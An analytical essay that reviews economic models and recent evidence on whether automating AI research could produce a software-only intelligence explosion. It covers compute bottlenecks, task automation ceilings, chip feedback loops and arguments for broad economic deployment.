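Davidson points out that frontier training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The world can therefore run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet software progress hasn't slowed. This is good evidence against compute strictly limiting software progress in the world as a whole, but weaker evidence about a single company, because the leading companies' own compute grew enormously over the same period and they may have kept up their large experiments.

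Researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs by training a series of models of increasing size, plotting how performance improves with compute, and extending the curve. If a change helps more at larger scale, the curve may be steeper even among the small models. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve these methods, but they say the evidence on compute is mixed. Based on the limited data available, they say an explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier runs, and nobody knows whether they have to.

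### When better software makes experiments cheaper

So far, the argument for a compute limit has rested on the assumption that a fixed stock of chips can run only a fixed number of experiments. Davidson replies that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability.

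This changes the mathematics a lot. Let *C* be the compute that runs the AI researchers and *K* the compute for their experiments, with both fixed. If software quality *A* multiplies what each can do, the growth equation becomes

*dA/dt* = *δ* · *F*(*A* · *K*, *A* · *C*)^*λ* · *A*^(1−*β*)

Doubling both inputs doubles *F*, so we can take *A* outside the brackets:

*dA/dt* = *δ* · *F*(*K*, *C*)^*λ* · *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*)

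The exponent is the same as in the model without experiments, so progress again accelerates if *r* is above 1. The elasticity no longer affects this condition because the supply of researchers and experiments would grow together, even if neither could substitute for the other.

AI labour and the number of experiments that can be run may not grow at the same rate. Experiments consist mostly of training models, while AI researchers are models that have already been trained, so an improvement to one may do little for the other. If the elasticity is below 1, whichever grows more slowly limits progress. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, a thousand times the labour only doubled output. If software also let the same computing power run ten times as many experiments, output would rise about 20-fold, still far less than the thousandfold increase in labour.

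A harder problem is that companies usually use better software to train a more capable model, not to train the same one with less computing power. Frontier runs then improve as fast as experiments do, and the number of frontier-size experiments doesn't change. This is why Chan and colleagues note that efficiency improvements don't by themselves remove the limit in Whitfill and Wu's second version.

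A company could get around this for a while by holding its models at one level of capability. Each improvement would reduce the computing power needed to run both the AI researchers and their experiments, so the company could run many more researchers and later use them to design a better model. How well this would work depends on whether researchers at that level are good enough. A company might also find it hard to hold back while its competitors released better models.

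### New evidence from 2026

The most relevant new experiment measures how much compute good judgement can save. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and human experts eight AI research problems. The participants chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code, so programming skill mattered little. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours. At least two of the 24 experts tried each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt as the standard.

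The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as that standard (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so its better choice of experiments helped as much as a chip 2.3 times as fast would have. Since December 2025, this advantage has doubled about every three months among leading models.

These results support Davidson's view that better researchers need less compute, but they also show how his argument could fail. Jaffe and Sherburn found no such acceleration in the quality of the *final* results, which doubled only every 14.6 months from 2023 to 2026. Reaching a known level with less compute may be easier than going further with the same amount. Jaffe and Sherburn also designed the problems to give quick feedback on a single chip, so the results can't show whether judgement can replace experiments that need thousands of chips at once.

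If one attempt takes 40 hours on one chip, a company with a million experiment chips and 20 million AI researchers could let each researcher make an attempt about every 33 days. A 2.3-fold advantage would cut that to about two weeks.

Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement from July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Under Whitfill and Wu's method, this could suggest that AI labour easily replaces other inputs, because OpenAI devoted a larger share of its compute to AI labour as that labour became cheaper for what it could do. But the AI may be replacing human programmers rather than experiments, and the share could still be small after growing 100-fold. Naam's figures for OpenAI, in which tokens per researcher grew far more than experiments did, would fit a shortage of chips better.

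Cunningham and colleagues still describe the evidence on substitution as inconclusive and found no data on what companies spend on running AI for research.

### Measurements that would settle it

The best test would be a randomised experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could randomly vary how much research labour and experimental compute each team gets, then compare the teams' progress. They note that this would be expensive, though less so with AI labour than with human labour. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also concludes that targeted experiments would help more than further analysis of the weak historical data.

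A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But the effect of doubling one input varies little with the elasticity of substitution between them. With equal weights on the two inputs, twice the researchers would raise output by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5, by 41% at 1 and by 46% at 2, and managers can't guess that precisely. Ten times the researchers would multiply output by 1.8, 3.2 and 4.3 at the same elasticities, so a survey should ask about changes at least that large, and a randomised test should include them.

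Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. With several years of these figures, along with the prices, researchers could replace the one-third ratio that Whitfill and Wu had to assume.

None of this would show whether experiments have to grow with frontier runs. To find out, a company could go back over changes it tested at several sizes and check how often the ones that did best in small tests also did best at full scale. If the smallest reliable test stayed the same size while frontier runs grew a hundredfold, the computing power needed for experiments would become a much weaker limit. If that test also grew a hundredfold, a larger AI workforce would need more chips to keep progress accelerating.

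## Check what happens while AI can do only part of the research

Most of the calculations so far start from the day AI can do all AI research. Until then, people still do the tasks that AI can't, and everything else may have to wait for them. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert. If a few such decisions can delay a whole field, AI might have to surpass researchers at every part of their job before an intelligence explosion could begin, which would make the AI-researcher claim much more demanding than it sounds.

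*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) shows that how much AI speeds up research in any field depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Karthik Tadepalli, 2026) works out the implications for AI research.

### Two ways for AI to improve

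The usual growth equation lets enough mediocre researchers stand in for a brilliant one, which Tadepalli finds implausible. He therefore splits research into many tasks and lets AI improve in two ways:

- **Capability**, *α* (alpha), is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
- **Efficiency** is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. An AI that writes better code for the same cost counts as more efficient, not more capable.

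A company has *L* human researchers and a fixed amount of compute for running AI workers. Multiplying that compute by efficiency gives *X*, the size of the AI workforce measured in human researchers. People can work on any task, but AI can work only on those within its capability. The company divides the work between them to get as much research done as possible.

Research output improves software quality *A* through the same growth equation as before, in which *λ* measures how much parallel work helps and *β* measures how much harder improvements become to find. Better software then helps research, because a 1% rise in *A* makes AI *η*% (eta) more efficient and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by *μ*% (mu).

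The last ingredient is *σ*, which here measures how well extra output on one research task makes up for too little on another. This differs from the elasticity that Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate, which is between researchers and compute for experiments. *σ* also describes how easily AI labour replaces human labour, as long as the AI workforce is large enough for the tasks it can do. Nobody has measured *σ* for AI research, so Tadepalli borrows 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of automation. Any value below 1 makes every task essential, so a company can't make up for a lack of research ideas by writing more code.

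### The ceiling set by human tasks

Suppose AI does all the tasks within its capability instantly and for free. Research output still can't exceed the output of people working alone multiplied by

(1−*α*)^(−1/(1−*σ*))

With *σ* = 0.61 and half the tasks automated, this ceiling is 2^2.56, or about 6. Moving people off the automated tasks lets twice as many work on each remaining task, which doubles output. Unlimited output on the automated tasks then roughly triples it. With 90% of tasks automated, the ceiling is about 370.

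The next table compares the ceiling with the results of Tadepalli's formula for two AI workforces of limited size. The larger has 4,000 AI workers for each human researcher, the ratio from Chan and colleagues' estimate. The smaller has four, which would be the ratio if three tenfold errors had inflated that estimate. All figures in the table are multiples of what people would produce alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling | 4,000 AI workers per person | 4 AI workers per person |
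|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.9 | 5.9 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 370 | 280 | 5 |
| 99% | 130,000 | 3,500 | 5 |

With 4,000 AI workers per person, the tasks left to humans are the main limit on the company's research until AI can do about 96% of the work. After that, the main limit is the number of AI workers. With only four AI workers per person, that switch happens much earlier, and research output never exceeds five times the human level, however capable AI becomes.

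Software progress speeds up less than research output grows. With *λ* = 0.6, six times the output makes progress about three times as fast, and 370 times the output makes it about 35 times as fast.

The ceiling is also very sensitive to *σ*. Tadepalli considers values from 0 to 0.83. At 90% automation, the ceiling ranges from 10 to about 760,000 across these values, so the figure of 370 is more an illustration than an estimate. At 50%, it ranges from 2 to 59.

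### Why the smaller return decides

The ceiling rises as AI learns to do more tasks, so it prevents an explosion only if it rises too slowly. Tadepalli shows that progress keeps accelerating on fixed compute, with a fixed number of people, only if both of these numbers are above 1:

*r_E* = *λη*/*β*

*r_C* = *λμ*/((1−*σ*)*β*)

The efficiency returns, *r_E*, are how many times the AI workforce doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, which is the familiar *r* applied to the cost of running AI. The capability returns, *r_C*, are how many times the ceiling doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Dividing by 1−*σ* makes *r_C* larger, because shrinking the human share by a given percentage raises the ceiling by a larger percentage.

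Research output can't exceed the ceiling or the total workforce, *L* + *X*, so in the long run it grows only as fast as the slower-growing of the two. If *r_E* were 3 and *r_C* were 0.8, the number of AI workers would grow rapidly, but they would have to wait for people to finish the remaining tasks, which economists call a Baumol effect. If *r_E* were 0.8 and *r_C* were 3, AI could do more and more kinds of work, but the company would have too few AI workers to spread across them.

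AI doesn't have to surpass people at everything to cause an intelligence explosion. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some share of the tasks, but an explosion can still happen if that share shrinks fast enough. Every task is essential, so research would stop without people, and AI would never reach even adequacy in Cotra's sense, let alone parity. This supports Shulman's view that large partial contributions may be enough. Chan and colleagues had earlier reached a similar conclusion from a model of both software and hardware, in which fast enough automation could overcome the bottleneck from tasks that resist automation. They call this evidence indirect and say we lack data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

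### From task lengths to capability

Tadepalli estimates both returns from growth rates. AI efficiency has recently doubled about 1.33 times a year, and the number of research staff at leading companies has doubled about 1.24 times a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives *r_E* = 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which of them AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own model development into 378 categories and rated how automated each one is, but it released only the totals. Tadepalli uses task lengths instead:

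1. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length means the time a skilled person needs. Since 2023, the longest time horizon has doubled every 131 days.
2. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer.
3. He estimates how working hours divide between short and long tasks. According to his fit, each doubling of the time horizon automates 60% of the work that remains.
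4. He credits software with 46% of the growth in time horizons and leaves out the rest, which came from more training compute.

In symbols, *r_C* = *k* · *s* · *g_h* / ((1−*σ*) · *g_R*). *k* = 1.31 describes the spread of task lengths, *s* = 0.46 is software's share, and *g_h* = 1.93 and *g_R* = 0.86 are the yearly growth rates (in natural logarithms) of time horizons and research staff. With unrounded inputs, *r_C* is 3.45. At this pace, software alone would cut the human share of research by about two-thirds a year. If AI could do half the tasks today, it could do 90% in about 17 months.

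Tadepalli then repeated the calculation 200,000 times with different values for the six inputs:

| | Main estimate | 95% range | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns, *r_E* | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns, *r_C* | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| The smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

An intelligence explosion therefore occurs in 49% of the draws. In another 37%, only efficiency falls short. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. Those ranges also make capability look less secure than the main estimate does, with a median *r_C* of 2.01.

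### How far to trust the estimates

The rate of efficiency progress matters most. An explosion occurs in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest. Tadepalli's main figure is a weighted average of four studies that disagree badly:

| What the study measured | *r_E* using that study alone |
|---|---|
| Cost of running a model that reaches a fixed score on science questions | 1.36 |
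| Compute for training language models | 1.15 |
| Compute for training image-recognition models | 1.07 |
| Only those training improvements that help equally at any scale | 0.10 |

The cost of running a model is the right measure here because it determines how many AI workers a company can afford. But that study covers only a few openly available models over a short period. The last study leaves out improvements that became more valuable as training runs grew. If such improvements would run out on a fixed stock of chips, we should expect progress to fizzle out. Research effort may also have grown faster than the number of staff. If we count compute for experiments as part of that effort, *r_E* falls to 0.8.

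The capability estimate rests on few long tasks. METR (2026) expanded its test suite to 228 tasks for Time Horizon 1.1 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. But people have completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, and METR or the tasks' creators estimated how long the rest would take. Tadepalli's fit uses the 15 timed tasks longer than four hours, none of which took more than 18.5 hours. If he includes everything over one hour, each doubling of the time horizon automates only 30% of the remaining work and *r_C* drops to about 1.4, which is still above 1 but leaves much less room for other errors.

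I would worry more about step 2.

 

The length of a task is a poor guide to its difficulty if the hard part is judgement. An expert may need only five minutes to choose which of ten experiments to run, but AI could be worse at that than at programming tasks that take an expert a day. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended research on their own, and distinguishes this from their ability on tasks with checkable answers. If people keep making the open-ended decisions, time horizons could double many times without reducing that part of the work. Companies might still speed up AI research without fully automating such work, according to the same paper.

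Tadepalli also leaves out compute for experiments, and a shortage of it could stop an explosion even if both returns are high. On the other hand, the model treats AI with better research judgement than any human as merely more efficient at that task, so it can't represent an explosion that comes from superhuman judgement. It also assumes that people always keep some tasks, so it doesn't describe what would happen after full automation.

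Cunningham and colleagues measure the feedback loop without dividing research into tasks. They estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI tests, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, the figure has been about 9%, though it seems to be rising. This is consistent with Tadepalli's estimates, because his conditions describe long-run growth, and the loop can be too weak today even if both returns are above 1. Two of the economists write in a 2026 METR note that several bottlenecks could make an acceleration die out, but that the evidence isn't overwhelming for any of them.

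### Apples out of reach

Tom Cunningham had earlier proposed a quite different picture of partial automation. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, while robots pick quickly but reach only the low ones. If *h* is the share of apples within the robots' reach, *p* the effort people put in and *q* the effort robots put in, then the share of apples left is

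*h* · *e*^(−*p*−*q*) + (1−*h*) · *e*^(−*p*)

Suppose the robots can reach 60% of the apples. Working alone with an effort of 3, they leave 43% on the tree, and doubling their effort only reduces this to 40%. People working alone with an effort of 3 would leave 5%. If people add an effort of 1 after the robots' first 3, 16% of the apples are left, compared with 37% without the robots. But each further unit of human effort still removes 63% of what remains, so the robots provide a one-time gain without making people any faster.

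On this view, each new generation of AI finds a burst of improvements and then stops finding more. Cunningham and Shetty estimated in spring 2026 that agents could improve a well-studied program as much as a professional could in a week to a month, but running the agent twice would not double the gain.

Their evidence comes partly from a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Over 77 records, the time fell from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Muon, a new training method devised by people, cut the time by 21%, while two improvements by AI systems saved about 1% each. In a separate project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an AI agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that worked, which together made training about 11% faster. Karpathy said they were real improvements he had missed, but not groundbreaking research. These examples are from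 early 2026, and AI can probably do more of this work now. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests that October, the best model chose experiments more efficiently than people did in their best attempts.

Progress can still run away in this model if the improvements AI finds make AI itself more capable. Each doubling of AI's time horizon would have to produce enough improvements to more than double the time horizon of the next generation. Whether it would depends on how many undiscovered improvements are just beyond AI's current abilities, which nobody knows. Cunningham and Shetty call this part of the model a proof of concept.

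They assume that there are plenty of robots and that the limit is the range of tasks robots can do, while Tadepalli finds that the number of AI workers is more likely to be the limit. Both could be right at different times. In the earlier example with 4,000 AI workers per person, the tasks AI couldn't do were the tighter limit until AI could do about 96% of tasks.

They also disagree about how partial automation affects the pace of research. According to Tadepalli, AI that can do half the tasks speeds up every later project, because each project needs the same kinds of work. In Cunningham and Shetty's model, AI finds whole improvements by itself and then runs out of ones it can find. Real AI systems do both, since an agent can write the code for a researcher's new idea and also search for small speed-ups on its own. Cunningham and Shetty say their model covers only the independent work, so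 it probably understates how much today's AI helps.

### Weak links across the economy

Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti are much less optimistic about speed. In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), they model the whole American economy and treat tasks as *weak links*, meaning that any one task can hold back output however well the others go. They set *σ* at 0.3, about half of Tadepalli's value.

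Jones and Tonetti find some support in history. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even with machines improving as fast as they did. Better machines helped mainly because they took over more of the work. The estimate relies on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks businesses had automated and when, a measurement Jones and Tonetti call heroic.

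In one of Jones and Tonetti's examples, machines become infinitely productive at 95% of all tasks, but output rises only 3.6-fold. Tadepalli's ceiling for the same share of tasks is about 2,200-fold. Much of the gap comes from their different values of *σ*, but even with Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, Tadepalli's formula gives 72-fold. The rest arises because Jones and Tonetti keep workers at their original tasks in this example, while Tadepalli moves everyone to the tasks that still need people. His assumption makes more sense inside an AI company, where a programmer whose work AI has taken over can help plan experiments. It would be less reasonable if only a few people had the judgement those tasks require.

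Jones and Tonetti also simulate future economic growth, with automation speeding up the discovery of new ideas. If machines keep improving as they have in American business generally, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. And if people must always do 3% of the tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at their work, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

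The explosion takes so long partly because the economy grows slowly at first. The paper's rough check uses the formula 1/((*Φ*−1) · *g*), where *Φ* (phi) is the strength of the feedback and *g* is the initial growth rate. In the computer-industry case, *Φ* is 2.06 and *g* is 4.2% a year, which gives 23 years. With the same feedback but Tadepalli's rate of AI efficiency growth, 0.92 a year, the formula gives about one year. Weak links in the economy could therefore delay an economic explosion by decades without implying a similar delay for AI software.

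Their examples of work that may resist automation for a long time include running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through the night. None of these tasks is part of AI research. But their simulations produce new ideas from the economy's general output, so research can't become more automated than everything else. The simulations therefore assume a link between AI progress and the wider economy. People who think an intelligence explosion only requires AI to outcompete AI researchers reject that link.

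## Check how much of the rest of the economy must take part

The two claims are the ends of a scale, and an intelligence explosion might require AI to reach any point on it. The first point is software research, which a few thousand people do. Next come the design of chips and chip-making machines, then chip manufacture and energy supply, and finally all other jobs. An industry can also take part without AI outcompeting the people in it. The industry might only need to keep growing, or to use AI for a little of its work.

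### Three feedback loops

Forethought's three feedback loops cover this scale up to chip manufacture. The earlier estimates of *r* describe the software loop. In the chip technology loop, AI does all the research and design work at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Existing factories then produce better chips, which can run more and better AI researchers. In the chip production loop, AI and robots also mine the materials and build and operate the factories, so the number of chips grows too.

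Forethought expects the loops to start in that order and to keep running. Software should come first partly because AI companies have records of their own researchers' work. Chip engineers often pass on their skills through apprenticeship, which leaves fewer records for AI to learn from, and they have to test their ideas physically. Chip production also needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly compared with other areas of AI.

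| Loop | Work AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance together with the loops above it | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All AI research | Training a model (months) | 50% | 50% | 10^12-fold |
| Chip technology | All computing hardware research | Refitting factories and printing chips (many months) | 65% | 75% | 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | All labour for building and running chip factories | Building factories (years) | 80% | 90% | 10^5-fold on Earth |

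These are estimates of the chance that progress would keep speeding up once AI does all the work in the loop. Forethought calls them very rough, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

The boundaries between the loops are not sharp. A factory can often start printing a new Nvidia design without delay, but an improvement to ASML's machines has no effect until someone has built and installed the new machines. AI that outcompeted chip designers but not ASML's engineers would fall between two rows of the table.

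None of the three loops includes teaching, nursing or most of the other work in the economy. If the 90% figure is roughly right, the strict form of the whole-economy claim is probably wrong. AI could sustain an explosion by taking over a large industrial supply chain and leaving everything else to people, though that would still be a much bigger task than replacing AI researchers.

### Why the slower loops are likelier to keep accelerating

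The historical returns to research on computing hardware are about 5, far above the threshold of 1. Forethought expects a lower figure after counting only cognitive work and allowing for physical limits, but still thinks it is likely to be above 1. Its estimate for software is 1.2, so a much smaller error would put the true value below the threshold.

Forethought is more confident about chip production because building a second factory doesn't require a new idea. If twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and chips, the growth rate stays constant, and any improvement in the robots raises it. Scarce raw materials would slow growth, though innovation has more than made up for such scarcity in the past.

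Chip production therefore starts very close to the threshold, and it may accelerate only slowly. Suppose a robot economy takes a year to double, and each doubling also makes the robots 5% more productive. The tenth doubling then takes about eight months, and all ten take about eight years instead of ten.

Forethought's combined chances of acceleration, 75% for the first two loops and 90% for all three, are lower than they would be if the loops were independent. With independent chances of 50% and 65%, at least one of the first two loops would accelerate 83% of the time, and adding the third would raise this to 97%. The combined chances could be higher still, because two loops that are each too weak alone might be strong enough together. Forethought's lower figures therefore imply that the same problems, such as steeper diminishing returns than the historical data suggest, tend to weaken several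 loops at once.

The slower loops are more likely to accelerate, but each has less room to improve than software. Chip technology might gain only a factor of 100 with the current way of making chips. The rest of its millionfold gain would require approaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that ordinary computation can use. Chip production could grow a billionfold beyond the figure in the table, but only by capturing all the sun's energy from space.

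Forethought describes three scenarios that it finds fairly plausible:

- **Gradual.** Software and chip technology are too weak to accelerate progress. An explosion begins only once AI and robots also produce the chips, and it starts at about the pace of 2020–2024.
- **Bumpy.** Software becomes about 1,000 times as efficient in a rapid burst, then slows down. The chip loops start slowly some time later and eventually become extremely fast.
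- **Rapid.** Software becomes at least a million times as efficient within months. The resulting technology shortens the delays in the chip loops, which take over before progress slows noticeably.

The gradual scenario would mostly support the view that AI has to take over far more than research, while the rapid one would support the view that AI only has to outcompete AI researchers, even though the chip industry becomes involved later. The two scenarios would also involve different countries. A software explosion could use chips that are already mostly in the United States, while a long industrial expansion would favour places that can build quickly, such as China and the Gulf states.

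### A network of research sectors

Forethought estimates the loops separately and then combines them by judgement. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) puts them into one model. It starts from *semi-endogenous* growth theory, the family of models that includes Jones's 1995 equation, and connects the research sectors in a network, where progress in one makes research in others more productive. For example, better chips can run more AI programmers, and better software can run more AI chip designers.

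In this model, automating research strengthens two feedback loops. The *technological* loop runs through the research sectors, and the *economic* loop runs through output, because a richer economy can pay for more research. Growth becomes explosive (faster than exponential) if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

Cunningham and colleagues, who build on this work, describe how to calculate the total strength of such a network. The strength of a loop is the product of the strengths of its links. Suppose software that is 1% more efficient makes AI 0.8% more capable, and AI that is 1% more capable finds improvements 0.5% faster. The loop then has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The strengths of separate loops add together, so several loops can cause an intelligence explosion even if each is too weak to cause one alone.

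In the main simulation by Davidson and colleagues, which follows recent trends in AI progress, AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years. A singularity here means infinite growth at a finite date, so the result is best taken as a sign of very fast progress before that date.

### What the 5% contributes

A much simpler model of the same kind shows how the 5% could matter. Let the size of the AI workforce be *S* · *H* · *M*, where *S* is the efficiency of AI software, *H* is the computation a dollar buys, and *M* is the money spent on AI chips. AI does all the software research and a share *f* of the work everywhere else. The number of people stays the same, and companies spend a fixed fraction of the economy's output on chips.

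Now suppose the AI workforce grows by 1%:

1. Software research effort rises by 1%, which eventually improves software by *r_S*%, where *r_S* is the returns to software research.
2. Chip research effort rises by *f*%, which eventually improves chips by *r_H* · *f*%, where *r_H* is the returns to chip research.
3. Economic output rises by *f*%, and spending on chips rises with it.

Progress accelerates if the three effects add up to an increase of more than 1% in the AI workforce:

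*r_S* + *r_H* · *f* + *f* > 1

With the historical value of 5 for *r_H*, the left side is *r_S* + 6*f*, so automating 5% of the other work adds 0.3. The next table applies this to four values of *r_S* from earlier estimates and examples. The last column uses a more cautious value of 2 for *r_H*.

| *r_S* | Total with software alone | Total with 5% elsewhere | Share needed elsewhere | Share needed if *r_H* is 2 |
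|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | none | none |
| 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 10% | 20% |

If *r_S* is above 1, software progress can accelerate on its own, and automating other sectors only makes a singularity come sooner. In the growth equation with *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.5, for example, *r_S* is 1.2. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, software could reach a mathematical singularity after about five and a half years with no automation in other sectors, unless a shortage of compute for experiments slows it down.

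If *r_S* is below 1, progress from software alone always fades, and the outcome depends on the rest of the economy. At 0.96, the estimate from OpenAI's growth, almost any automation elsewhere is enough to prevent the fade. At 0.7, automating 5% is exactly on the borderline, and at 0.4 it falls well short. How much the 5% matters therefore depends mostly on *r_S*, which nobody has measured well.

The simple model favours partial automation by assuming that a larger AI workforce always adds something, even when AI can do only 5% of the tasks. If every task is essential, as in Tadepalli's model, the gain is limited. With his elasticity of 0.61, unlimited AI labour on 5% of the tasks would raise a sector's output by only 14%. The economy would get a small one-time gain, and a shortage of human labour would soon hold back chip research again.

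A fixed 5% would then be nearly useless, and the share would have to keep rising. Davidson and colleagues similarly find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if tasks are automated fast enough. The 5% is best understood as an early stage of automation that spreads.

Even below the threshold, software keeps improving if human suppliers keep delivering more compute. In the growth equation, software eventually doubles *r_S*/(1 − *r_S*) times for every doubling of compute. Suppose compute doubles once a year. At an *r_S* of 0.7, software would eventually double a little over twice a year. At 0.96, it would eventually double 24 times a year, but if it started at one doubling every eight months, it would take about six and a half years to reach half that pace.

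In that last case AI progress depends on the wider economy, as the whole-economy claim says, but AI doesn't outcompete anybody outside software research. People could go on building factories and power stations much as they do now. Likewise, at the 5% stage of the main simulation, people still do 95% of the work in the other sectors.

### Explosive growth without an explosion in the laboratory

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu think the focus on research is a mistake. They worked at Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In an April 2025 interview with Patel, Besiroglu compared talking about an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines became far more powerful, but agriculture, transport, law, finance and cities changed too, and each change supported the others. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI to bring economic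 growth of 30% a year or more, but they don't expect that growth to come from a laboratory that improves its own software in isolation.

They argue that inventions need a suitable economy around them. Thomas Edison spent a long time looking for a good light bulb filament, but American homes had no electricity, so he also had to build power plants and lines before people could use his bulb. Similarly, nobody in 2005 had a design for the 2025 solar panel, and panels got cheaper as companies learned from producing them and as materials improved.

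Erdil and Besiroglu therefore think that everything has to grow at once. China's economy grew by over 10% a year through a massive build-up of capital and new technology, even though its labour force grew much less. AI could expand capital and labour together, so they expect growth to be faster than China's was.

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Erdil and Matthew Barnett, supports this view with figures. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Research and development, including publicly funded work, accounted for only about 0.4 percentage points of that, while about half came from giving workers more capital. The United States also spends some 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. Automating ordinary work should therefore add more to the economy than automating research.

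This is a good argument about where AI's economic value will come from, but it applies much less to AI progress. AI research could contribute very little to national output and still determine how quickly AI improves. Unlike Edison's light bulb, better software can run on existing infrastructure.

Erdil and Barnett also expect AI to automate much ordinary, more routine work before it can take over research, because research takes more than abstract reasoning. They list 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judge that abstract reasoning alone is enough for only six. The others include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples.

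AI research involves no tissue samples, however, and Chan and colleagues report that AI already writes most of the code at the companies that build it. So far, automation seems to be reaching AI research unusually early. Epoch AI's observation that better programming tools had brought no dramatic acceleration also seems dated, because METR has since guessed that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

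In the interview, Erdil agreed that the smallest loop able to produce much better AI "could be much smaller than the entire world". He doubted that it could be as small as a cluster of robot factories in a desert, because the chip industry needs materials from all over the world. But his main point was that a small, separate AI economy would be inefficient, since AI could use existing suppliers and markets instead. This is much weaker than the claim that participation from the whole economy is necessary.

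Patel also asked how likely a software-only explosion would be if human-level AI arrived in 2027. Besiroglu answered that the chance would be "quite high", because compute wouldn't have grown much by then, so the progress must have come from software. At the time, Erdil didn't expect AI that could do all remote work until around 2045, and Besiroglu expected it about five years sooner. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI will probably outperform the best human research teams in 2027, Besiroglu's reasoning suggests that a software-only explosion is likely.

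### Why AI may need practice in the world

Erdil's other reason for expecting broad deployment is data. Language models learned from text that people put on the internet over about 30 years. He asks us to imagine training a frontier model on only 100 billion tokens instead of tens of trillions. AI may need a similar store of examples to learn new skills, and the easiest way to collect them might be to deploy it throughout the economy.

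According to Chan and colleagues, internet data is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of AI progress after 2028. People may also struggle to provide useful demonstrations for systems better than they are.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI may automate AI research but denies, because of the shortage, that AI better than people in every field would quickly follow. He argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that a laboratory lacks the means to practise most things.

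Part of Reed's evidence is that companies now teach models new skills by building environments in which a model can attempt a task and receive a score. Mechanize says one engineer may spend a week building an environment that fixes a single failure in a frontier model. He thinks this piecemeal work would be unnecessary if training in one area carried over well to others.

Reed argues that for most jobs, the internet has descriptions of the work but no record of the work itself. Programmers publish their code, so a model that learns to predict code is learning to program. But what's online about negotiating with an armed group or raising money for a company is mostly commentary. Reed gives the example of Dominion, a card game with plenty of strategy advice online. Anthropic's Claude could write compellingly about the game but wasn't great at playing it.

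Reed argues that even if better software let AI learn from fewer examples, as people do, it wouldn't help when there are no relevant examples.

Another reply is that AI could simulate the practice. He has two objections:

- **The laboratory can't tell whether the simulation is any good.** Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Reed points to SWE-bench, a test in which AI repairs real software. Human maintainers would reject almost half of the AI submissions that automatic graders accept. A laboratory that improved its models against scores like these might see an explosion on its tests and much less outside.
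- **Some of the information doesn't exist yet.** Nobody knows exactly what customers will want from a new product until they can buy it. Reed takes this point from the economist Friedrich Hayek and says that not even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator could get around it.

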